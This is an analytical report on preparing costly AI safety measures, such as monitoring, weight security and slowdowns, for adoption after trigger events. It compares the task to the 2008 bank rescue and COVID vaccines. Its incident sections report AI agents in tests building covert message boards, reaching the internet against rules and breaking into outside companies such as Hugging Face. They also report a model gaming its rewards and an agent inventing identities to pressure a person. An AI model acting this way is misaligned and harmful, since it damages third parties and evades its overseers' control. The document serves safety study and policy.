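# Choosing Which Costly AI Safety Measures to Prepare for Emergency Adoption

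## What are costly AI safety measures, and what does preparing one involve?

Costly AI safety measures are known ways to make AI systems safer that developers mostly leave unused because they require too much computing power or sacrifice too much speed or sales. A company that refuses such a measure in a normal year may want it urgently after an accident, a theft or a new law, and by then it can only use what somebody has already built. AI companies, governments and the researchers who work on these measures therefore face the practical problem of choosing which ones to build beforehand.

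In July 2026, OpenAI had to choose what to shut off and what to switch on when its investigation of a security incident had hardly begun. On July 19, an alert led its security staff to odd activity on an internal service. By the next day, they had worked out that several of OpenAI's own models, including an unreleased one, had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to do this. They were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and they had gone looking for the answers. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced strict controls on its infrastructure and acknowledged that they would slow its research. It later restricted access to the model mainly responsible, held back training runs and moved staff to security work, according to *The Hugging Face incident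 and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

In July, OpenAI already had a measure that would probably have helped, software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran this software on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little too favorable, because staff had by then tuned their monitors on this kind of behavior.

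### The kinds of cost

A costly safety measure lowers risk but uses so much compute (computing power), or reduces speed, revenue or usefulness so much, that a company would not adopt it unprompted. Compute is the easiest of these to quantify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the monitoring the company introduced after the incident at roughly 20 percent of the compute the monitored models use, though this varies widely between tasks.

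A check that must finish before a model's action goes through also delays each step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such check in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an automated detector that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment before the action runs. A single delay hardly matters, but delays add up for an AI agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, because it may take thousands of steps. Reviewing the actions afterwards avoids the delay, but some harm is then caught only after it has happened.

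Staff time can be the largest expense in the early weeks. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off model training to work on safeguards. This also put revenue at risk, because product teams stopped work on most new features. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that when Anthropic later sold shares to the public, its prospectus warned that safety measures could cost it revenue.

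Lost usefulness is harder to measure. A filter that stops a criminal from writing an exploit will often also stop someone trying to fix the vulnerability. Anthropic gives versions of its models with fewer safeguards to outside testers of hacking ability and to some partners who do defensive security work, because the standard safeguards get in their way.

The drawback that executives raise most often is losing ground to rivals. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If every developer observes the same delay, none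 loses its place, whereas a company has to pay for the compute used in monitoring whatever its competitors do. Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within one company from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between industry and government. So a law can remove much of a measure's competitive disadvantage without changing its engineering cost.

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that bear the costs, and outsiders can rarely check them. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date from which the company measures its six weeks.

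### Four candidate measures

In trusted monitoring, a company has a weaker AI model check the actions of a stronger one and pass anything suspicious to people. The company chooses a weaker model that it judges unlikely to scheme (to pursue goals of its own while hiding them). This model may miss things that the stronger one would catch, but the company has more reason to trust its reports. OpenAI's system of August 2026 has a similar layered design. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass whatever they flag to automated investigators that use more compute.

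A monitor can check a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts, as long as that reasoning is readable. During the July break-in, one agent wrote that its attack on an outside company was arguably unauthorized, and then carried on. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions whether it is about to do something harmful. Training can reduce monitorability. If a developer rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning, but in spring 2026 it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. The monitorability tax is the extra compute or lost capability that a developer accepts to keep the reasoning easy to monitor.

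Stronger security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, helps protect the model from theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Improving security involves steps such as cutting the number of accounts that can reach the weights and blocking outbound traffic from the computers that hold them. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states. Anthropic (2026), in the announcement of its revised safety policy, cites RAND's judgment that SL5 is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

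A slowdown is a deliberate delay or restriction of training, release, or internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public has it). Slowdowns vary widely. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 applied to the first stage of training, while smaller research continued. A slowdown needs little new technology, but it does need someone with the authority to order it and a way to tell when it can end.

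### From prototype to rehearsed procedure

Preparation is the research, engineering, testing, staffing and legal drafting that people do before adoption so that a measure takes less time to put into use. It starts with a research prototype, which shows that the idea can work, usually on tasks the researchers picked themselves. A tested system also runs on the company's real workloads, and its makers know how much it misses and how often it raises false alarms.

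False alarms matter because people have to act on the system's reports. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments (the tasks a model learns from), but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as mistakes, so the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

A rehearsed procedure specifies who receives an alert, who may stop a run and who may restart it, and the people it names have practiced it. Events at OpenAI show what can happen without one. In late May, a team there saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what that activity meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI has since written clearer escalation rules. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm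 is false.

Four terms describe the timing. A trigger event makes a company or government willing to bear costs that it refused before. The window is the time after that event during which adoption is both possible and still useful, so it can close in two ways: attention moves on, or the harm that the measure would have prevented has already happened. Better locks do nothing for weights that a thief has copied, though they may protect the next model. Lead time runs from the decision to adopt a measure until the measure works. The readiness gap is the amount by which lead time exceeds the window:

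readiness gap = lead time − window (where this is positive)

Suppose a measure takes twelve months to build, but willingness to pay for it lasts only three months after a trigger event. Preparation before the event then has to shorten the remaining build time by at least nine months.

Companies can pause risky work when the safeguards they need take only weeks to build. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while engineers built a detector for them. Few companies would pause for a year to build something larger, so early work matters most for measures on that scale.

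### If-then commitments and frontier safety policies

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already do a form of advance planning called if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model's release. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents this as a way to prepare for risks that do not yet exist without slowing the technology needlessly.

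A company publishes such commitments in a frontier safety policy. Twelve companies have one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Pistillo reports in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025) that critics find the policies too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify from outside. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism but defends the policies as first versions, which companies should publish early and keep correcting.

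Anthropic's experience is the best evidence of what such a promise achieves. Its first policy, of September 2023, set out increasingly strict safety levels and described the third, ASL-3, in detail. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build the filters against weapons-related requests that ASL-3 required. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. The higher levels remained largely undefined. In February 2026, with more capable models approaching, the company concluded that it might be unable to meet the requirements of those levels alone, and it rewrote the policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version dropped the commitment to pause and turned protection against theft by states into a recommendation to the whole industry. The old policy had included that protection, but no system was in place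 to provide it.

The "if" half can fail too. Anthropic found that its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. Its biology tests were inconclusive, and by the time a long laboratory trial produced results, stronger models already existed. Incentives are also a problem, because declaring a threshold crossed would have triggered very expensive duties for the same developer that made the declaration. Williams and Freund report that the company itself gave this as one of its reasons for the change.

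A company can also revise a voluntary promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to do so, although readers could easily think it had bound itself. An executive explained the change by saying that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer candor about that to a promise it would not keep. Yet Anthropic did delay its next training run nine months after dropping the commitment, so neither making the promise nor dropping it seems to have been a good guide to what the company would do.

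Most of these policies also tie safeguards mainly to what a model can do in tests, whereas the July 2026 signal that prompted OpenAI's response was something its models had done.

### Who decides

In the first hour, whoever is on call may make the decision. Company leaders and boards make larger choices. OpenAI briefed its Safety and Security Committee on the July controls and their effect on research. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the company's published risk assessment if the case for going ahead rests partly on Anthropic adding little to the risk that others already create.

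Regulators mostly receive information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the rules. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

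Heads of government can direct much larger resources, and China has gone furthest in fitting AI into its emergency planning. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and that year's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues still consider the country's measures for reducing catastrophic risk during AI development underdeveloped. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when they wrote. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model with possibly critical hacking abilities. The White House knew of the delay because the company had volunteered the information, an official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Amodei has since called for legislation to block the training or deployment of models that pass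 certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

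## Does preparing a measure in advance change what is adopted in a crisis?

People handling an emergency have little time to invent anything, so they tend to use proposals that somebody has already worked out. Preparation therefore helps those who have done it, whether or not their idea is good. The economist Milton Friedman gave this lack of new ideas in a crisis as his reason for developing policies that no government of the day would adopt. Only a crisis produces real change, he wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, and then "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) quotes the passage. Its editors have little sympathy for Friedman and recommend Naomi Klein's *The Shock Doctrine*, a book about the use of crises to push through free-market policies.

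The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three processes that run mostly independently. Problems gain and lose attention, specialists draft and revise proposals for years, and the political mood shifts with elections and events. A policy window is a short period when an advocate can bring a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood together. It may close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, because their first attempt fails and they give up, or because nobody has a workable proposal. Kingdon also found that a proposal must survive years of criticism from specialists, who ask whether it is feasible and what it would cost.

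Both accounts could exaggerate the value of preparation. Someone who starts from a successful reform will easily find the earlier draft behind it, but will seldom find the drafts that nobody used. It is more informative to start from an emergency and ask which parts of the response came from earlier work.

### The 2008 bank rescue

The US Treasury had a written emergency plan about five months before it needed one. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, two advisers to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, drafted a memo that became known as "Break the Glass". It listed four options for the government: buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. Swagel (2009) recalls more than a dozen versions of the memo and a proposed fund of $500 billion.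 The plan was still a sketch, which Kashkari later described as "No details, just concepts" (quoted in McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*).

The Treasury could not do much more in April because all four options needed approval from Congress, which nobody expected while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on the rescue, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that a failed request might itself have set off the collapse.

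After another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, failed on September 15, Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to carry out the option he preferred, buying mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29, and Congress passed an amended version on October 3. The Treasury then abandoned the plan to buy mortgage assets. Its staff would have had to run auctions in a market of more than 20,000 different securities, starting with small auctions in about December. Swagel estimates that spending the money this way could have taken two years or more. So the Treasury bought stakes in banks, an option Paulson had resisted because he disliked state ownership.

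That option needed a lot of redesign. Treasury staff had been working on a matching scheme, in which the government would invest on the same terms as private investors. By October few banks could find private investors, so the staff spent four days dropping the matching and writing terms for the government to invest alone. Because the government could not force a healthy bank to accept its money, the terms had to be attractive. The government's shares carried almost no voting rights and paid a 5 percent dividend for five years and 9 percent after that. On October 13 the heads of the nine largest banks accepted, and by late January the Treasury had put $194 billion into 317 institutions.

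The switch was possible because the law allowed the Treasury to buy mortgages and any other financial instrument whose purchase the Secretary judged necessary for market stability. Jester and colleagues had wanted broad powers because they doubted that asset purchases would be enough. Getting the law through Congress took 13 days from the Treasury's first draft, about three times as long as writing the investment terms.

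Legal authority had also mattered earlier that year. In July, Congress gave a regulator the power to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, and the regulator used it on September 7. Swagel writes that nobody had expected to need the power so soon. The Treasury, by contrast, had no power to rescue Lehman.

Officials had argued over the memo's options for months, which must have made it easier to change course within days. But the Treasury might well have decided to invest in banks without the memo, since the idea was old, academic economists were calling for it, and European governments were already nationalizing failing banks. The rescue also included a government guarantee of bank debt, which was not among the memo's four options and which officials began discussing only that week. Swagel credits the guarantee and the investments together with calming the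 markets, and cites an estimate by two economists that most of the benefit to investors came from the guarantee. Both insider accounts come from people defending their own work. Even by their accounts, preparation gave the Treasury a list of options and some half-finished designs, and officials did much of the remaining work in October.

### Coronavirus vaccines and the British influenza plan

Preparation made a larger and more measurable difference to COVID-19 vaccines. For SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, scientists had decoded the virus's genetic sequence by May 2003, and NIH, the US government's medical research agency, opened the first American vaccine trial about 19 months later. In 2020, NIH and the company Moderna took 66 days to get from the COVID-19 virus's sequence to the first human trial.

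Two pieces of earlier work explain much of the difference. One concerned the spike protein, which changes shape as a coronavirus uses it to enter cells. A vaccine works better if it presents the earlier shape to the immune system. Scientists first learned to design a vaccine around this shape while working on RSV, a common respiratory virus. Two 2013 papers moved NIH toward a general method for designing vaccines quickly, according to Route Fifty's *Government-funded scientists laid the groundwork for billion-dollar vaccines* (2020). Researchers then turned to MERS, another coronavirus, and found that changing two of the spike's amino acids held it in its early shape. The same change worked on the SARS virus and on a milder human coronavirus.

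The other piece was a method of manufacturing vaccines from mRNA, which carries instructions that the body's own cells use to make the protein. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) write in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that producing a protein vaccine for trials typically takes more than a year, while producing a vaccine from genetic material takes weeks. They also combined the two pieces in a MERS vaccine, which protected mice from a lethal dose of the virus.

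When Chinese scientists released the new virus's sequence on January 10, 2020, the researchers applied the two changes to its spike protein within 24 hours, on a computer, without new experiments. Manufacturing for human use began within five days, and the first trial opened on March 16. The first three COVID-19 vaccines cleared in the United States used the same design, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

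Testing in people took most of the remaining time. The United States authorized its first vaccine in December, about eleven months after the sequence appeared, while the previous record was four years, for mumps (Medical Xpress, 2020). Earlier research does not explain all of that gain, because governments also spent heavily in 2020 and trials produce results quickly when a disease is spreading. The comparison with SARS is also imperfect, because that outbreak had ended before the trial began and there was less hurry. A more cautious estimate of the time saved is about a year, which is how long it would have taken to make a protein vaccine.

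Britain also had a plan for a different virus, and it failed. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024), the government never properly tested the strategy and abandoned it in 2020 without applying or adapting it. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the full report's finding that officials had held no exercises for mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. They also had not considered a new disease that would reach pandemic scale and require contact tracing as a first step. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, recommended a new strategy, tested at least every three years.

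The vaccine researchers had also guessed the wrong virus, but they had prepared a component and checked that it worked on several related viruses. British officials had prepared a complete response to one disease without finding out whether any part of it would work for another. For AI, this favors measures that would be useful after several kinds of trigger event. For example, a company can use the same rehearsed procedure to stop a training run after a theft of weights or after an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. A plan written for one imagined incident may be no help in a different one, which is a reason to test candidate measures against several scenarios.

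### What companies would pay for anyway

A measure can be worth having and still need no help from outside. AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work, because harmful products damage their reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. In a simple model, a company keeps spending on safety until it reaches this point:

commercial return on one more dollar of safety work = commercial return on one more dollar of capability work

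Suppose a company reaches this point at $100 million of safety spending, and a charity then pays for $10 million of the same work. The company can cut its own spending to $90 million. If it does, the total amount of safety work stays the same, and the company will probably use the extra $10 million to make its models more capable.

Costly safety measures lie beyond that point by definition, so outside money displaces much less. Companies can also fall short of their promises. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), OpenAI publicly pledged its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but later left the team with 1 to 2 percent. Arbel adds that when a company shares a safety technique, it pays for the development and its competitors use the technique for free, which gives every company a reason to hold back.

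The incidents of 2026 made companies willing to pay for more safety work. Work that needed a charity in 2025 may now be something a company would produce itself within months. After a trigger event, a company has the money and motive to do the work but little time, so earlier outside work is worth roughly the time it saves. For Anthropic's detector for risky training environments, that would have been a few weeks at most.

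The model leaves out some factors, such as people at these companies who care about severe risks even when doing so brings no benefit, and who may do a better job than colleagues who aim for good scores on visible tests. Funders can still use the model to ask of any proposal whether a company would build the measure within a few months of wanting it.

### Suppressing the warnings

Safety effort may rise and fall with visible failures. Failures make companies and governments more aware of the risk, and they respond with more safety work. That work reduces the number of failures, so awareness fades and effort falls again. If so, a measure that prevents small failures today could also prevent the public alarm that would have led to a strong law or treaty.

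Vaccine research followed something like this cycle. According to BloombergQuint's *Record Pace of Coronavirus Trials Could Be New Normal for Vaccines*, investment in SARS and MERS vaccine research dried up once those outbreaks ended, and scientists said the 2020 coronavirus vaccine trial could have started even sooner if that investment had continued.

The worry is most serious for AI control, which means methods, such as monitoring, that keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. While models are too weak to take over from humans, control measures mainly prevent limited incidents. Later, models may be strong enough to take over unless control measures stop them, which makes those measures essential. Later still, control may not be enough. Someone who accepts this picture might develop control methods now but keep companies from using them until the middle period.

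Much of this objection doesn't apply to measures that are prepared but not yet in use. A monitor that nobody has switched on prevents no incidents, so preparing it doesn't remove the warnings that incidents provide. If anything, the thermostat argument is a reason to prepare, because it implies that willingness to adopt costly measures will arrive suddenly and then fade. Governments may also respond badly to a warning if they have no good proposal ready.

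Deliberately leaving a finished measure unused is much harder to defend. It means accepting real harm for a political effect that may never come, and it requires somebody to know when models have become dangerous. Monitoring also produces warnings by recording attempts that would otherwise go unnoticed, though these warnings influence governments only if companies disclose them. And a scheming model might behave well until it could win, leaving few early failures to learn from.

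### Careful companies falling behind

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* raises a different problem ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). It argues from four premises: companies with better models improve them faster, companies with stricter safety standards move more slowly, reckless companies are more likely to cause a disaster, and without regulation, cautious companies adopt more of what safety researchers recommend than reckless ones do. It concludes that new safety research slows the cautious companies, so investors move their money and a reckless company takes the lead.

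The essay describes the second premise as perhaps the weakest and lists several ways it could fail. A measure may not slow anyone much. Business customers may prefer a safer supplier, and a careless company may lose more time to an accident than it saved by skipping the measure. The essay argues that these effects are probably too weak to make the premise fail, partly because a badly misaligned model might hide its failures until it was too late.

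The history of car safety partly supports both sides. In 1956 Ford sold seat belts as a $9 extra and gained no competitive edge. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let its competitors use the design, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Arbel, who describes both cases, notes that Volvo acted nine years before federal law required seat belts in new American cars.

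For measures that companies do not adopt in normal times, the danger arises mainly after a trigger event. If an incident frightens only the company responsible, that company may take on the costs of the measures while its competitors do not. A law that binds every developer would avoid this, but legislators need something specific to require. Arbel argues that safety practices developed now would make later mandates more effective. They could also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, so a company that ignored them would risk losing a negligence case. The essay's best scenario combines strong safety research with strong policy work, so its argument better supports drafting legal requirements alongside the engineering than instead of it.

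### Taking more risk because help is on the shelf

Moral hazard occurs when protection against a loss makes people more willing to risk it. The Treasury worried about this in 2008. Bear Stearns's shareholders lost most of their money, which officials hoped would make others careful, but its bondholders and trading partners lost nothing. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had borrowed cheaply for years because lenders assumed that the government would repay the companies' debts if they could not.

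An AI company could reason in a similar way, training a more dangerous model now because it expects to switch on better monitoring or security later. If-then commitments permit this, and it is reasonable if the safeguard will be ready in time. However, Anthropic once promised protection against theft by states, and that protection was not ready in time.

The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bailout moves losses from investors to taxpayers, whereas a company that adopts a costly safety measure bears the extra computing, delay or lost sales itself. Expecting to need the measure therefore encourages less risk-taking than expecting a bailout. Nobody has good data on how much the prospect of future safeguards affects what AI companies do today, so any estimate of the problem's size relies on judgment.

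Executives can easily rely on a measure that exists only as a prototype, much as British ministers had an influenza strategy for nine years without a proper test of it. Honest reporting of readiness would reduce this risk. If outside testers publish how much a monitor misses and how long it would take to install, a company will find it harder to count that monitor as protection it already has.

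## Which events trigger adoption, and what did the incidents of 2026 lead to?

Which safety measures companies are willing to adopt after an event depends on what went wrong and how sure people are that AI caused it. A company that has just lost control of a model will pay for monitoring, for example, but may see no new reason to improve its protection against theft. The second half of 2026 is unusually well documented because several developers disclosed similar failures within two months, and two of them published much of what they did in response.

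### Five kinds of trigger event

When an AI system harms someone outside the company, the press will probably cover it. People may not blame the AI, since the same facts can fit a software fault, a careless contractor or a human attacker. The developer can often determine the cause if it has kept the model's logs and written reasoning. The company's window for adopting new safety measures probably lasts from a few weeks to a few months, while staff investigate and customers ask questions. During that time, executives will accept measures that would have stopped that particular act, such as using computing power for monitoring or pausing the activity that went wrong.

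Misalignment that a company catches in its own tests is easier to attribute, because researchers can rerun the model and examine what it was trained on. But nobody outside the company has been harmed, so the pressure to act comes almost entirely from staff. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, for instance by piling up disclaimers to score well on honesty. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty and reinstated those only after repairs. Findings like these can justify days or weeks of lost work. The opportunity to adopt costly measures ends when the problem seems to be fixed, even if the fix has only hidden it.

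A theft of model weights clearly concerns AI, but the company may never discover it. Claude models broke into three organizations during tests in 2026, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. If a theft becomes known, the company will readily pay for security, and a government that fears a foreign rival may offer money and staff. That willingness could last a year or more, because the thief will want the next model too. A theft probably makes a slowdown harder to accept, since a competitor now has the same model.

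A capability threshold can trigger action before any harm occurs. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It then required monitoring whenever the model used tools, not only in training and tests. Attribution is not a problem here, though people can dispute whether the model crossed the threshold. The window for adopting measures lasts until the developer releases the model widely or competitors catch up, which OpenAI expected to happen soon. Measures that apply only to the new model, such as strict isolation or a later release, are the easiest to accept.

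A company must comply with a legal mandate whether or not people agree about what caused an incident. The law also stays in force until legislators repeal it, and its start date gives engineers a deadline. Mandates are best suited to measures that a company refuses to adopt for fear of losing ground to competitors. But legislators seldom pass such laws until another event alarms them, so mandates tend to come late.

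These lengths of time are rough judgments, as there have been too few cases to measure.

### The dispute over warning shots

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", a limited disaster or near miss that convinces everyone of the danger in time to prevent a larger disaster. A shocking event can overcome denial, and it lets people see that others are alarmed too. It also makes AI a pressing issue for voters who already distrust the industry but care more about other things.

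*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) rejects this hope. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more capable AI, considers it callous to wish for a disaster. But the essay mainly argues that people will not understand a disaster unless somebody has prepared them for it.

Elmore imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and decides that some intensive-care patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard a similar story before.

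According to Elmore, an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. A commenter on Elmore's essay cites the writer Gwern's argument that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Because a near miss does little damage, some people may see a warning where others see a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft patched it, and people came to treat the threats as a joke.

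Another commenter, Stefan Torges, is more hopeful. Torges cites political science research on how shocks open periods of rapid policy change, and thinks the launch of ChatGPT was one such shock. It led to a burst of policymaking, although not much of it lasted. Torges agrees with Elmore that using such a moment well takes a lot of groundwork, but is unsure what it should be.

Elmore's evidence is fairly thin. It consists mainly of a personal reaction to ChatGPT and two episodes in which experts argued about definitions while, in Elmore's view, the public lost interest. The general claim is also hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that the public was not ready for an event that had no effect. The prediction about ambiguous causes is easier to test, and the incidents of 2026 are a good test of it.

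### How the models reached Hugging Face

The trouble at OpenAI began two months before the break-in. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI ran this service so that models without internet access could still install software. Other agents found such notes and started using the service as a message board. Late that month, an agent discovered how to make Artifactory send requests to the internet on its behalf.

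On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By July 8, the agents had made a new board by writing messages into folder names.

In ExploitGym, the test they were taking, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. On July 10, an agent looking for help elsewhere found 14 Hugging Face access credentials exposed online and shared them. Over the next two days, the agents used two previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then collected more credentials across four regions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

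Much of this effort didn't even help the agents cheat, because most of them already had the hidden string. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found the string, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

Some agents saw what was happening on the board and refused to join in. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product.

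OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. For specialists, it nearly met Elmore's conditions, because many had expected agents to escape from tests and the models' written reasoning left little doubt about what they had done.

### The later disclosures and their disputed causes

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as a fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic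 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

These models had internet access because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had left the connection open, not because they had escaped. Their prompts stated that they had no access. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, also in a test by Irregular. Its model exploited a weakness in another company's service. In *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (2026), Pardesi and Dey cite a report in The Information that the model also changed that company's internal systems. Irregular replied that the model had carried out no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

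In the same week, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had misbehaved in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code, according to WTOP News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

An incident that a company keeps private may lead to repairs there, but it cannot alarm anyone else. Google's incidents became public only when The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. During tests by Irregular in May, Google's Gemini model guessed or found passwords and entered three real companies that had the same names as fictional ones in the exercise. It stopped when it recognized that the companies were real. Google told the companies but not the public because it considered that its safety measures had worked, according to Financial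 Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. By the time the story broke, Google was one of the few large developers that had not admitted a lapse, as Sabin noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

People could reasonably disagree about what had gone wrong. The models were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and one contractor's tests linked three of the companies. On July 30, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

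The explanation a company accepts affects which measures it will pay for. If the cause is a badly configured network, checking the connection before each test is enough and costs very little. If the models are reckless, the company also needs to watch them where the network is configured correctly. Elmore was right to expect confusion about causes, but at Anthropic it lasted only weeks and did not delay the first repairs, probably because the company had complete records and a commercial interest in using them.

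### How the companies responded

The first changes were to the tests and training runs, and more followed in the fall. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

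Six days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

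| Response | When | What existed before | Cost | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitors all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models | By August 18 | Monitoring of many training runs and most internal coding | About 20% of the compute monitored | The July incident |
| OpenAI pauses one kind of training | For two weeks, before August 18 | No new technology needed | Delayed research; largest planned run still on hold on August 26 | The incident and Astra's abilities |
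| OpenAI moves staff to security and alignment | By August 26 | Existing safety teams | Unpublished | The incident and Astra's abilities |
| Anthropic stops hacking tests and adds a detector that blocks escapes | July 23; tests running again by August 31 | Mostly checks of sampled transcripts afterwards | Interrupted testing and engineering time | Its own incidents |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers | From April | Existing security teams | Most new product features on hold | Growing exposure to attack |
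| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | October 9 | No internet by default in hacking tests | Less realistic tests | Claude's actions on real websites |
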